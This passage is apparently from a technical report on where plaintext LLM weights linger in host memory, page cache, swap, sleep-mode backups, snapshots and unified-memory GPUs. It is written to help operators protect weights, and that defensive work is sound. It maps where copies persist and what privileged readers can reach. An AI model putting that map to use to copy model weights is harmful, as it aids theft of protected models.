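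Qwen3-32B took 112 seconds to load in vLLM when encrypted, compared with 7.6 seconds unencrypted. Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about 8 times, but their measurements for the six models range from 6 to 20 times and average about 13. The comparison also favours the unencrypted files because they must already have been in the page cache. The test machine stored its models on a single hard disk, which could not have delivered 65 GB in 7.6 seconds. The relative difference would be much smaller after a cold start from slow storage. Once the model was loaded, encryption had no noticeable effect on its speed.

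A server can use the format if the operator replaces the safetensors library with the CryptoTensors library, which offers the same functions. Loaders that read the file's bytes directly, such as InstantTensor and fastsafetensors, would need their own decryption code. Without it, they might load the ciphertext as weights without raising an error, because the layout is unchanged, and the model would then output nonsense.

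Under tensor parallelism, the processes can no longer share one set of plaintext pages. With CryptoTensors, each process decrypts separately and must decrypt a whole tensor even if it needs only part of it. A server running eight processes can therefore hold eight plaintext copies of the same tensor.

### A disk volume with a throwaway key

An operator with a local disk can give an unmodified server readable files without keeping them all in RAM. The helper creates a dm-crypt volume with a new random key that exists only in kernel memory. It then decrypts the model onto this volume instead of tmpfs. Linux systems have long protected swap with temporary keys in the same way.

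The disk receives only ciphertext, under a key that nobody has saved. The page cache still fills with plaintext, but a disk now backs it, so the kernel can evict the pages it has written and `POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED` works again. If the helper flushes each file to disk and drops it from the cache before starting the next, and the loader drops each file after use, only a small part of the model is in RAM at any time.

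After loading, the operator unmounts the file system and closes the volume, which removes the key from the kernel. The 140 GB left on the disk are then unreadable, so the operator does not need to overwrite them. A power failure has the same effect.

The encrypted volume requires an additional write of the whole model, which takes 70 seconds for 140 GB at 2 GB per second. Operators may also want to leave the volume open so that restarts do not need the key service. While it is open, root can read the files as easily as on tmpfs, and someone who has the disk and can read kernel memory can get the key and decrypt the model. The main remaining advantage over tmpfs is then lower RAM use.

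### Peak plaintext for a 140 GB checkpoint

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Suppose that it comes in 28 equal files and has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. Its largest tensor, which has one row of 8,192 weights for each of 128,256 vocabulary entries, then takes 128,256 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 2.1 GB. The minimum plaintext for each unit of decryption is:

- whole model: 140 GB
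- one file: 140 ÷ 28 = 5 GB, or 3.6% of the model
- one tensor: at most 2.1 GB, or 1.5% of the model

The actual methods add copies to these figures. The table leaves out the driver's small staging buffers and any pinned memory.

| Method | Peak plaintext in host memory | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tmpfs, with mapped loading | 140 GB | Deleting the files and ending every open handle and mapping, or unmounting |
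| Tmpfs, with eager loading by eight processes | At least 140 + 8 × 5 = 180 GB | As above for the files; each process frees its own buffers |
| Whole model in one process's buffer | 140 GB | The process freeing the buffer or exiting |
| One file at a time in a reused buffer | 5 GB | Overwriting or freeing the buffer |
| CryptoTensors, one process | At least 5 GB if decrypted tensors stay until the file closes | Probably closing each file and releasing its tensors |
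| CryptoTensors, eight processes | At least 8 × 5 = 40 GB on the same assumption | As above, in every process |
| Throwaway-key volume, dropping each file from the cache | About 5 GB | Dropping the pages, then closing the volume |

If eight processes each decrypted the whole model into a private buffer, the buffers would total 1,120 GB, so this method suits models that run in a single process. An unmodified server generally expects all the files to be present when it starts, which makes it hard to decrypt one file at a time with the tmpfs method. Of the methods in the table, only the throwaway-key volume can keep the peak near 5 GB with an unmodified server. SGLang can already drop each file from the page cache after loading it, but vLLM's operators would have to add that step or accept that most of the model may be in the page cache until loading ends.

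A purpose-built loader can hold far less plaintext in memory at once if the file format allows it. A loader using a cipher such as AES-GCM can detect tampering only after processing the whole encrypted unit, so a careful loader has to hold the unit's full plaintext before using any of it. For the vocabulary tensor in CryptoTensors, that unit is 2.1 GB. A format that encrypts the weights in 64 MiB chunks would reduce the unit to about 0.05% of the model. Zhu and colleagues note that CoreWeave's Tensorizer already supports encryption in chunks.

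## Weights kept in host memory while the server runs

The copies described so far are left over from loading, and the model runs just as well without them. Some servers also keep weights in host memory on purpose, either because the GPUs have no room for them or because the operator wants fast restarts. These copies can last as long as the service does.

### vLLM's two offloading methods

CPU offload keeps some of a model's weights in host memory while the model serves requests. vLLM has two offload methods, both off by default. Both normally keep the offloaded weights in pinned memory, which the operating system cannot swap out.

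In the first method, the GPU reads the weights directly from host memory. vLLM moves each chosen tensor to pinned host memory and gives the GPU an address for it. The GPU then reads these tensors over its link to the host in every forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers. It keeps no lasting copy of them, so the server can't work without the host copy.

The operator sets the amount to offload per GPU. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a 24 GB GPU with a setting of 10 GiB can load a 13-billion-parameter model that needs at least 26 GB. With eight GPUs, the same setting would put about 80 GiB of weights on the host. The last tensor moved can take the total past the set amount, because vLLM's source code checks the running total before it moves each tensor.

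The second method copies whole layers to the GPU shortly before the model needs them. The copies go into a small set of GPU buffers, which later layers reuse, while the originals stay on the host. vLLM divides the layers into groups and offloads the last few of each group. With groups of eight and two offloaded, layers 6, 7, 14, 15, 22, 23 and so on stay on the host, counting from zero:

share of layers on the host = 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

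Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so 20 of them (25%) would stay on the host. About 4 GB of the model's 140 GB lies outside the layers, so the 20 layers take up about 34 GB. If the number of layers is not a multiple of eight, the share of layers on the host can be slightly smaller. A 61-layer model would offload 14 layers, or 23%, because its last five layers form an incomplete group.

Each forward pass has to transfer those 34 GB again, which takes about a second at 32 GB per second, the speed of each GPU's link in IBM's test server. Prefetching hides this delay only if the GPU has a second's worth of other work to do during the transfer, so a busy service has good reason to offload as little as possible.

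Prefetching can also leave an older copy of the weights in memory. vLLM first loads the offloaded weights into pinned storage. If it then processes them, for example by quantizing them, the results can end up in new, unpinned CPU tensors. vLLM has to pin these too, because copying from unpinned memory would disrupt the timing of its transfers. The storage that held the unprocessed weights is then no longer in use, but PyTorch's allocator keeps freed pinned blocks, so the older copy may stay in the process's memory until someone empties the host cache.

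### Offloading the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 40 layers with 384 experts each and uses six per layer for each token, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Experts are therefore obvious candidates for offloading, and vLLM lets operators select them by name.

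Offloading all the experts puts nearly the whole model on the host. In V4.1-Flash, each expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 by 2,304 weights, so the experts hold:

3 × 5,120 × 2,304 × 384 × 40 ≈ 544 billion parameters

The experts hold all but 8 billion of the main network's 552 billion parameters. Someone who copied only the experts could not run the model, but a defender should still treat this arrangement as exposing the whole model.

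Operators can combine the name filter with layer groups. With the same groups of eight, offloading only the experts in two layers of each group would put about 136 billion parameters in host memory.

### Engram tables

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to fetch another 196 billion parameters from host memory. They belong to Engram, a pair of large lookup tables at layers 1 and 14. For each token, the model hashes the sequences of the last two, three and four tokens in eight ways each, which gives 24 row numbers per table. It then combines those rows and adds the result to the data passing through the layer.

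*Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that each table has 384 million rows of 264 bytes, or about 101 GB. The two tables together total 203 GB (about 190 GiB). vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide lists them at about 183 GiB, which matches the size of the weights without their scaling factors.

The tables suit host memory because the row numbers depend only on the input tokens. They are available before the forward pass begins, so the server can fetch the rows early. The server also needs very few rows at a time. A step that generates one token for each of 128 requests uses about 3,000 rows per table, or 0.8 MB.

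Huang and Liu say that serving programs now keep these tables in host memory, but SGLang splits them across the GPUs by default, according to its *DeepSeek V4 1* guide. Moving them to host memory leaves more room for the KV cache, the GPU memory that holds the model's working data for each open request. LMSYS (2026), which publishes SGLang's announcements on its blog, reports that the move increased KV cache capacity by 36% on four GPUs, at comparable speed. DeepSeek keeps the tables in GPU memory when the model generates text for reinforcement learning, because host memory is scarce during that work. Two servers running the same model can therefore differ by 203 GB of plaintext in host memory.

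SGLang can hold the host tables as one shared copy or as a separate part for each GPU's process. Either way, all the rows are on the host. A separate part goes out of use when its process exits, while a shared copy lasts until every process using it has exited.

Huang and Liu's SlackTier moves the tables to NVMe drives to free RAM, which also removes most of the exposure. On a server with four H200 GPUs, the serving process used 223 GiB of host memory with the tables in RAM and 34 GiB without them. SlackTier reads with direct I/O, so the rows do not collect in the page cache. The host holds only the 4 KiB pages that recent steps requested, and a cache of about 1 GB on the GPUs holds frequently used rows.

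The layer 14 table is easier to move from host memory to drives than the layer 1 table. Layer 14 needs its rows about 9.3 milliseconds after a step begins, and reading them from a drive takes 2 to 4 milliseconds. Moving that table alone had no measurable effect on speed and would take about 95 GiB of weights out of host memory. Layer 1 needs its rows after about 0.3 milliseconds, so the GPU has to wait for any row not in its cache. With both tables on four drives, the average time per output token rose by at most 1.4%.

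Those results come from raw drives. If dm-crypt had to decrypt each page, there would be at least five milliseconds to spare for it at layer 14, but any extra time at layer 1 would add to the delay. The encrypted volume would also have to stay unlocked while the model runs, so moving the tables would not stop root from reading them.

SlackTier can also fetch rows from another server's memory over the network, which needs no cache and lets one copy serve two model instances. The plaintext is then on a machine that may have no GPUs, in which case a security review limited to GPU servers would miss it.

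### Sleep mode

Sleep mode lets a vLLM server release most of its GPU memory without shutting down, so that another model or a training program can use the GPU. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* guide describes two levels that discard weights from the GPU. Level 1 first backs up all the weights in host memory. Level 2 backs up only the other data that the model placed on the GPU during loading, such as tables for encoding token positions, so the server must later get its weights again from the checkpoint or a training program.

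In a worker log in imokuri's *vLLM Sleep Mode* (2025), level 1 sleep freed 83.04 GiB of GPU memory by copying 75.16 GiB to host memory and discarding 7.88 GiB. According to vLLM's guide, level 2 sleep for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs frees 80 GiB per GPU and backs up 2.35 GiB per process, or 9.4 GiB for the server.

Those 9.4 GiB may include some weights. vLLM keeps tensors that it computed from the weights, and it backs up an entire block of GPU memory if the block mixes parameters with other data. Operators can name parameters for level 2 to preserve, which is useful when a training program updates only part of the model. Preserving V4.1-Flash's Engram tables this way would add about 203 GB to host memory if the tables had been on the GPUs. If they were already in host memory, vLLM would leave them there without copying them.

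### What happens to the backup after waking

vLLM's source code shows that waking the server does not remove the level 1 backup from memory. When the server goes to sleep, vLLM asks PyTorch for a pinned host tensor for each block of GPU memory that it wants to keep. It copies the block there and releases the GPU memory. On waking, it allocates GPU memory again, copies the data back and drops its reference to the host tensor. It does not overwrite the tensor first. It also empties PyTorch's cache of GPU memory, but not the separate cache of pinned host memory.

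By default, PyTorch's allocator therefore keeps the backup's blocks, and a server that has slept once at level 1 can hold a complete plaintext copy of the weights until its worker processes exit. A later sleep at level 2 does not reliably clear that copy, because it needs far less pinned memory and may reuse only a few of the blocks. The default sleep backend still works this way, according to vLLM's *sleep mode backend* documentation.

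imokuri's log fits this reading of the code. The first sleep took about 42 seconds, and later ones were much faster. At the rate that Alibaba's engineers measured for RTP-LLM, pinning 75 GiB would take about 24 seconds. Later sleeps could skip that step if the pinned blocks were still there, although other one-time costs may also have slowed the first sleep.

To release the backup, each worker process has to call `torch.accelerator.empty_host_cache()` after waking. vLLM waits for each copy to finish before dropping the tensor, so the blocks should be free by then. The next sleep will be slow again because vLLM has to pin new memory. The delay may be unacceptable for a server that sleeps every few minutes, but it matters little for one that sleeps overnight.

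Level 2 avoids the full backup at little cost for small models. vLLM published these times for switching models on an A100 GPU in version 0.11.0:

| Model | Waking from level 1 | Waking from level 2 | Starting a new server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.26 s | 0.85 s | 37.6 s |
| Phi-3-vision | 0.82 s | 2.58 s | 58.1 s |

Most of the time saved comes from keeping the process alive, along with its compiled GPU code and memory setup. Keeping the weights in RAM, as level 1 does, saved less than two seconds more. That difference should grow with model size, since large models woke from level 1 in 3 to 6 seconds, while level 2 must reload every weight. Level 2 also needs access to the readable checkpoint at each wake, and reloading puts the weights back in the page cache unless the loader avoids it.

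### Caches that prepare a host for the next start

Operators keep weights in RAM largely because model servers restart often. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks in an NVIDIA cluster that ran about 150 model instances at a time, or about one restart per instance every three days. The median restart took 3.5 minutes, during which the GPUs were reserved but produced nothing.

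The simplest way to prepare a server is to load a model's files into the page cache before anyone needs the model. Huawei Cloud does this in DeepServe, a platform that starts and stops models as demand changes. Its cluster manager predicts which models will need more instances and loads their files into the page cache of standby servers, according to *DEEPSERVE* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Each server has 1.5 TB of RAM, enough for ten models with 70 billion parameters or a hundred with 7 billion.

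A server can therefore hold plaintext weights for models that it has never run. If a prediction is wrong, the weights may stay there until other files displace them. A list of the servers running each model would omit these copies. DeepServe's other loading method copies weights directly from the accelerators of a running instance to those of a new one. It requires an instance that is already running, but not a preloaded host copy.

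Other operators keep the weight files in `/dev/shm`, the tmpfs directory that Linux provides for shared memory. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured load times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose checkpoint is 805 GB. The standard safetensors loader took 117 seconds from disk and 67 seconds from `/dev/shm`, while InstantTensor took 73 and 46 seconds. Using `/dev/shm` would therefore save an operator 27 to 50 seconds per start, but would keep 805 GB of plaintext in RAM permanently.

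FlashBoot, ScitiX's own system, makes better use of a host copy. Before the first start, an offline step writes each GPU's weights to files in the layout the GPU will use. A daemon (background program) then reads the files into shared memory with direct I/O. The serving process attaches to the same pages, pins them and sends them to the GPU in a few large transfers. Once the weights are in shared memory, V4-Pro loads in 2.1 seconds and the smaller V4-Flash in 0.4 seconds.

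For V4-Pro, the shared memory holds 217 GB for each of four GPUs, 868 GB in total. This is more than the checkpoint, partly because each GPU needs its own copy of some weights. The prepared files on disk are a second set of model weights, which the operator has to encrypt separately.

FlashBoot can be fast without holding the weights between restarts. Reading V4-Pro from disk takes about 60 seconds, but the daemon can do it while the serving process starts up. In NVIDIA's tests on other hardware, starting vLLM took 80 to 92 seconds even without loading any weights. An operator could therefore delete the shared memory after each load and let the daemon refill it at the next start, with little or no added delay. They should check that the deletion worked, since shared memory follows the same rules as tmpfs files.

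### Saving a whole process

A process checkpoint saves a running program's state so that the program can resume without repeating its startup. This differs from a model checkpoint, which is a set of weight files. NVIDIA's driver can save a process's GPU state by copying it to host memory.

vLLM has an experimental mode that uses this feature. It puts the server to sleep at level 1 and then saves the remaining GPU state, so the host has to hold both the full weight backup and the driver's copy. The mode rejects level 2, which means that an operator can't use it without putting all the weights in host memory. The saved state exists only in RAM and is lost if the process dies.

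Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running model servers across a cluster, also writes a server's state to storage. Its snapshot tool fully starts a server, copies the GPU state to host memory and saves it together with the process's ordinary memory. Unless the weights are held elsewhere, the snapshot contains all of them in plaintext. Encrypting the original weight files does not protect the snapshot, so the operator has to encrypt it as well, control who can read it and delete it when the model is withdrawn. Restoring the snapshot passes the weights through host memory again and can leave the snapshot's contents in the page cache.

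### Keeping the weights on the GPU between restarts

When a serving process crashes, its GPU is usually unharmed. This was true of at least 4,443 of the 5,762 restarts (77%) in NVIDIA's records. In these cases, the GPU loses the weights only because the process that owned them crashed. If a separate process owns the weights, a new server can use them in place, and the operator no longer needs a host copy for fast recovery.

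LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* describes such a daemon for SGLang, the Weight Cache Daemon. One daemon per GPU loads the weights, completes any quantization and keeps the result in GPU memory. When SGLang restarts, it maps that memory into its own process without copying it. For Ling-2.6-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters, loading the weights took 495 seconds from disk and 0.63 seconds from the daemon. Total startup time fell from 8.8 minutes to about 32 seconds.

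vLLM's "ipc_cache" format works on the same principle, as does Dynamo's GPU memory service. Dynamo can also keep a second, idle server on the same GPUs, ready to take over. The idle server shares the first one's weights, so it needs only 4 to 8 GiB of additional memory per GPU. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues compared the recovery times of vLLM on eight B200 GPUs:

| Recovery method | Where the weights wait | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
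|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | Page cache | 106 s | 157 s |
| Snapshot containing the weights | Storage | 41 s | 190 s |
| GPU memory service | GPU | 80 s | 92 s |
| Snapshot without weights, plus the service | GPU | 17 s | 26 s |
| Idle second server, plus the service | GPU | 4.6 s | 5.4 s |

For the larger model, every method that kept the weights on the GPU was faster than those that copied them back. Restoring the full snapshot was slower than an ordinary restart because NVIDIA's tool copies GPU memory back piece by piece. An operator who wants fast recovery from crashes therefore has little reason to keep the weights in the page cache.

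The host copy is still useful when a GPU fails or the server reboots, because the weights on the GPU are lost. The server has to load them again from storage, which requires the decryption key. SGLang may also need the files after an ordinary crash. If the restarted server's settings differ from the daemon's, for example in how it splits the model, SGLang ignores the daemon and reads everything from disk. That restart would fail if the operator had locked the weight files. If the files were still readable, it could create a new page-cache copy without the operator noticing.

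The daemon's first load leaves files in the page cache, as any other load does, so the operator still has to drop them once. The daemon also gives programs on the same machine a new way to reach the weights, because it grants access to GPU memory through a local socket. LMSYS still lists security hardening as future work, so operators should restrict which accounts can connect to that socket.

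## Machines whose CPU and GPU share memory

With a separate GPU, the weights the model runs on are normally in the GPU's own memory, so the operator can remove any copy that loading left in host memory. If the CPU and GPU share memory, the running copy is itself in host memory, so the operator can reduce two plaintext copies to one but cannot remove the last one while the model is serving requests.

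### Three memory designs

In Apple silicon, NVIDIA's DGX Spark computer and its Jetson boards, the CPU and GPU share one physical memory. DGX Spark has 128 GB, with no fixed portion reserved for the GPU (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, the company's monitoring tool can't report total GPU memory on DGX Spark because the GPU has no dedicated memory.

Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems have two memories. A GH200, for example, has 96 GB on the GPU and 480 GB attached to the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing*. A 900 GB/s link connects the CPU and GPU, which NVIDIA says is about seven times as fast as current-generation PCIe. The link is coherent, meaning each processor can use the other's memory directly and the hardware keeps the data consistent between them.

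A GPU on PCIe also has its own memory, but the link is much slower, so programs normally copy the weights across once.

### Two copies in one memory

Most loaders on these machines read the file through the page cache, allocate a GPU buffer and copy the weights into it. The buffer comes from the same RAM as the page cache. Wang, Yang and Chen (2026) found in *UMLoad* that loading Qwen3-1.7B this way took an extra 3.7 GB, the size of the model's weights.

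Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Ingestion Tax*, measured the overhead of the copying on an Apple M5 Max with 128 GB of memory. Their test multiplied 12 weight matrices of 88 MB each by a vector, with all the files already in the page cache. They compared PyTorch and MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, with a method that lets the GPU use the mapped file pages directly.

| How the weights reach the calculation | GB per second | Copies in RAM |
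|---|---|---|
| MLX's usual constructor | 53 | 2 |
| PyTorch's usual transfer | 61–82 | 2 |
| Copying through two alternating buffers | 134 | 2 |
| Using the mapped pages directly | 516 | 1 |

Simply reading the weights ran at 517 GB per second in this test, so direct use lost almost no speed. The slower rates apply when a program copies the weights again each time it needs them, which can happen when a second full copy doesn't fit in RAM. A program that copies the weights once and keeps the copy is just as fast as one that uses them directly. Qwen2.5-72B generated 7.14 tokens per second from mapped pages, 7.23 from a permanent second copy and 0.94 with repeated copying.

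To use the weights directly, the program maps the file, gives the GPU driver the addresses of the mapped pages and passes the result to PyTorch or MLX as an ordinary tensor. The mapping must be shared. When Si and colleagues used a private 60 GB mapping, macOS turned it into 58 GB of anonymous memory as the pages were locked for the GPU. The model's answers can still be correct, so an operator has to check memory use to notice the second copy. Each tensor must also start on a page boundary, so ordinary weight files usually need a one-time conversion, which produces another set of files to encrypt.

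Using mapped pages directly saves more memory when several processes run the same model. With four processes running a 7-billion-parameter model, private copies added 32.6 GB of anonymous memory, compared with 1.1 GB for mapped pages. With two processes running a 32-billion-parameter model, private copies added 61 GB and pushed 31 GB of cached file data out of RAM. Each process then produced less than 0.1 tokens per second, compared with 3.6 to 5.5 with mapped pages.

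### Which copy to keep

The kernel can evict the mapped copy, but it probably won't while the model is in active use. When Si and colleagues filled 105 GB of the M5 Max's memory with idle data, a 25 GiB set of mapped weights that the GPU read on every pass stayed entirely in RAM.

But a server that runs from mapped pages needs the file for as long as it runs, so the operator can't lock it and root can open it. If the server keeps its own copy instead, the operator can drop the cached pages and lock the file. The server's own copy is therefore better for an operator who is mainly worried about someone with root access copying the file. If swap is on and unencrypted, mapped pages are still safer against a stolen drive.

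UMLoad could avoid this choice. When a program asks to copy weights to the GPU, UMLoad takes the file's pages out of the page cache and makes them the GPU buffer's memory. This leaves one copy that no longer depends on the file, so the operator should be able to lock the file once loading ends. If the CPU reads the mapped file again, the kernel reloads it into new pages, which creates a second copy. Peak memory during loading was 1.01 to 1.02 times the file size, compared with 1.1 to 2.0 times for existing loaders. UMLoad changes the GPU driver, so an operator can't get the same effect from a setting in vLLM or PyTorch.

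Loaders that overlap reading with copying don't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the Run:ai streamer's staging buffer grew from 3.7 GB for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 10.4 GB for a 7-billion-parameter one. GPUDirect Storage doesn't help on DGX Spark either, because it runs there only in compatibility mode, which reads through host memory.

### Direct use on other hardware

Si and colleagues tried the same approach on machines of all three designs. The table shows how fast the GPU could read weights from mapped file pages and from memory allocated for the GPU.

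| Machine | Memory design | Mapped pages, GB/s | GPU allocation, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | One memory | 516 | 518 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 9700X | One memory | 35 | 30 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | Two memories, coherent link | 350 | 3,063 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 Ti | Separate GPU on PCIe | 48 | 815 |

On the AMD machine, direct use made llama.cpp 1.21 times as fast and cut its peak memory from 8.13 to 4.20 GiB for a 4.36 GiB model. A separate GPU needs its own copy of the weights. Direct use made it fetch them across PCIe for every token, which slowed llama.cpp by a factor of 39, from 146.9 to 3.79 tokens per second.

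On GH200, where the decrypted weights reside depends on the model's size. A model that fits in the GPU's 96 GB of memory runs much faster from there, and the operator can then free the host copy. The table's figure of 350 GB per second is for 119 GB of weights, which do not fit. Streaming them to the GPU in pieces reached 355 GB per second, so it had little advantage over leaving them in host memory. Si and colleagues also ran a 145 GB version of Qwen2.5-72B from file pages in the CPU's memory, at 2.48 tokens per second. As with CPU offload, those weights have to stay in host memory while the server runs.

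### Cached weights take memory from the GPU

A file left in the page cache has very little effect on a server with a separate GPU, but on DGX Spark and Jetson it noticeably reduces the memory available to the GPU.

*Understanding Unified Memory on DGX Spark Running NemoClaw and Nemotron* (Denneman, 2026) describes a machine with 121 GiB of usable memory. After a large model was loaded, programs were using 94 GiB, less than 1 GiB was free, and the other 27 GiB was cache, which included data from the model file. The file was probably larger than 27 GiB, since the model's process held about 88 GiB of GPU memory. On a machine this full, loading a model can push much of its cached file out of RAM, whereas IBM's 1.2 TB server had room for the whole file.

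The cache can also be much larger. A memory report in *DGX Spark becomes unresponsive (“zombie”) instead of throwing CUDA OOM*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows about 98 GB of cached files and 1 GB of free memory. The kernel could reclaim most of the cached memory, but it must do so before the GPU driver can use it. The post suggests that a sudden large request may fail during that wait.

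Downloading a model can cause the same problem before a server loads it. In *The DGX system itself takes up 20GB memory?*, a DGX Spark owner reports that the download filled the memory and vLLM would not start until the cache was flushed. llama.cpp started without a flush.

Jetson users describe similar failures in *vLLM container on Jetson Thor*. For one user, memory stayed occupied after the container had been removed, and later starts failed until they dropped the cache. When loading Qwen3-235B across two boards, the same user had to drop the cache during startup, just after the weights had loaded. Otherwise vLLM calculated that it had about −20 GB available for its KV cache.

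NVIDIA's staff started and stopped a smaller model ten times without reproducing the failure. They still measured 48 to 56 GiB of cache each time the server was ready, so a large cache can persist without causing visible problems. These totals cover all cached files, not just weights. Some users also reported lockups that dropping the cache did not fix, which suggests that the boards failed to recover other memory as well as page cache.

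In its vLLM instructions for machines with unified memory, NVIDIA recommends flushing the cache by hand. The command uses the same `drop_caches` setting that removes leftover weights, so it serves both performance and security. But users tend to flush just before starting the next model, which leaves the old weights in RAM while the machine sits idle. A defender would instead flush as soon as loading finishes.

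vLLM pull request 35929 proposed dropping cached weight files as part of loading. The safetensors loader in vLLM's source code had no such step in June 2026, so the fix had apparently not been merged by then. Later that summer, the author of *Inkling on Two DGX Sparks* still needed a patch of their own to reclaim memory after each tensor. Without it, memory use during loading briefly reached 2.5 times the size of the weights. The model's 170.7 GB came to about 85 GB per machine, so loading would have needed some 213 GB on machines with about 121 GB each.

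vLLM does have a different remedy. On GPUs that share the CPU's memory, vLLM's memory check counts reclaimable page cache as free. This should prevent needless refusals to start, but it leaves the weights in the cache and takes away one of the operator's practical reasons for dropping them.

### How Grace systems present GPU memory to Linux

Linux can treat the GPU memory of a Grace system as ordinary system memory. In the driver's original default mode, this memory appears as a NUMA (non-uniform memory access) node, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) Whitepaper* (2025). Linux uses NUMA nodes to represent banks of memory at different distances from the processor. On a Grace Hopper machine, Linux lists one node for the CPU, one for the GPU and seven for possible partitions of the GPU, as NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace Machine* shows.

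In this mode, an ordinary program can allocate GPU memory without CUDA, and the kernel may cache files there. A weight file's page-cache copy can therefore end up in GPU memory, alongside the copy that the model runs on. Si and colleagues deliberately placed a tmpfs file in GPU memory, showing that file contents can reside there. The GPU read the file at about 3 TB per second, compared with about 360 GB per second when it was in the CPU's memory.

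It may also happen by accident. In *GH200*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user running video analysis found GPU memory in use that belonged to no process. This memory use grew with the page cache, and dropping the cache freed the memory. The files were video rather than weights, and NVIDIA did not confirm the explanation in the thread, but the behaviour matches the whitepaper's description.

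The alternative is Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM), in which NVIDIA's driver keeps control of the GPU memory. The GPU's nodes still appear in Linux but contain no memory, so the kernel can't put cached files there.

A machine's mode depends on its driver and how it was set up. In October 2025, CDMM was off by default except in Kubernetes deployments that used NVIDIA's GPU Operator with driver 580.65.06 or later. On the DGX Station GB300, it is the default from driver R610, according to NVIDIA's *Mixed Coherency Environment*. It is the default on all these systems from R615, the driver that comes with CUDA 13.4, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms*. Administrators can choose a mode by setting the driver option `NVreg_CoherentGPUMemoryMode` to `driver` for CDMM or `numa` for the older mode. The change takes effect only after they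 reload the driver or reboot.

### What a privileged reader can reach

NVIDIA describes the two modes in terms of performance and memory accounting, and does not document what root can read in each. In NUMA mode, Linux counts GPU memory as RAM, so a tool or crash dump that covers all system memory could capture a complete copy of the weights from the GPU, even after the operator has cleared every copy from the CPU's memory.

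With CDMM, a dump of the memory that Linux manages should leave out the weights in GPU memory, and ordinary programs must use CUDA to access that memory. But the CPU can still address it over the coherent link, and root controls the driver that manages it. CDMM therefore helps prevent accidental exposure, such as through a crash dump sent to a support engineer, but it may not stop an attacker with root access.

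DGX Spark, Jetson and Apple silicon have no separate GPU memory that could be hidden from the operating system. A full memory dump taken while the model is running can contain all the weights, even if the operator has dropped the page cache and locked the files. On these machines, restricting root access and disabling or encrypting memory dumps protects the running copy, which clean-up after loading cannot protect.

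## What remains after memory is released

Dropping a cached weight file, deleting a tmpfs copy or emptying PyTorch's pinned cache returns pages to the kernel but, by default, does not erase the weights. They stay in RAM until something else overwrites them. By then the kernel may also have written some of them to swap or to a dump file, and clearing RAM does not erase those copies.

### Freeing, reclaiming and overwriting one page

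Under tensor parallelism, a process may copy a 4 MiB slice of the example matrix into a separate block of memory before sending it to the GPU. One page of that block holds 2,048 weights at 16 bits each. After the transfer, PyTorch frees the block, but the C library may keep it. If it does, and the process serves the model for a month without reusing the block, the 2,048 weights stay in that page the whole time.

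When the library releases a page or the process exits, the kernel adds the page to its free memory without erasing its contents. Ordinary programs can no longer read the page, but a privileged reader still can.

The kernel overwrites the weights only when it reuses the page. Before giving the page to another program, it fills the page with zeros, so one user's program never receives another's data. If the kernel uses the page to cache a file, the file's contents replace the weights, but if it stores its own records there, it may overwrite only part of the page. *CODIC* (2021), a proposal for erasing data inside the memory chips, points out that an operating system that erases memory only just before reuse can leave sensitive data there indefinitely.

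Zeroing a buffer before freeing it clears only the physical pages that hold the weights at that moment. The kernel sometimes moves data from unpinned pages to other physical pages, for example to assemble a larger free block, and the old bytes remain in the original pages.

### The init_on_free option

Linux has two boot options for clearing memory. With `init_on_alloc=1`, the kernel zeroes nearly all memory when it allocates it, including memory for its own use. With `init_on_free=1`, it zeroes pages as soon as they are freed. Only `init_on_free` shortens the time that weights spend in free memory. Both are off by default unless whoever built the kernel chose otherwise, according to the patch that introduced them (Potapenko, *mm*). Cook wrote in 2020 that Ubuntu, Arch and Debian appeared to ship with `init_on_alloc` on (Cook and Hladky, *init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options*). A server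 with only `init_on_alloc` on can still hold old weights in its free pages.

Potapenko measured the effect on speed by compiling Linux with 12 parallel jobs. With `init_on_free`, the build took 8.4% longer and the time spent in the kernel rose by 24%. With `init_on_alloc`, the build time did not measurably change. The help text for `init_on_free` lists a typical slowdown of 3–5%, and up to 8% in synthetic tests. Clearing memory at release slows the system more than clearing it at allocation because the processor has to fetch memory that no program is about to use.

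Clearing released memory should slow a model server less than a compiler while it is serving, because a compiler constantly starts and ends processes and a model server mostly keeps the memory it has. The main delay comes when the server releases a large copy of the weights. In a kernel discussion hosted by Openwall (2020), a developer reported that clearing 64 GB of huge pages (pages much larger than 4 KiB) at boot took 24 seconds in a virtual machine. At that rate, clearing a 140 GB model would take about 52 seconds. A loader could drop the cached file from a background thread so that clearing it does not delay the first requests. A patch from May 2026, *mm/page_alloc* (Linux kernel mailing list, 2026), would have the kernel clear pages in batches, which should be faster.

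With `init_on_free`, any step that releases pages to the kernel also erases them. The option does nothing to pages still in use, including cached files, mapped files and blocks that PyTorch or the C library keeps for reuse. On a server that never drops its cached weight file, it leaves the largest copy untouched.

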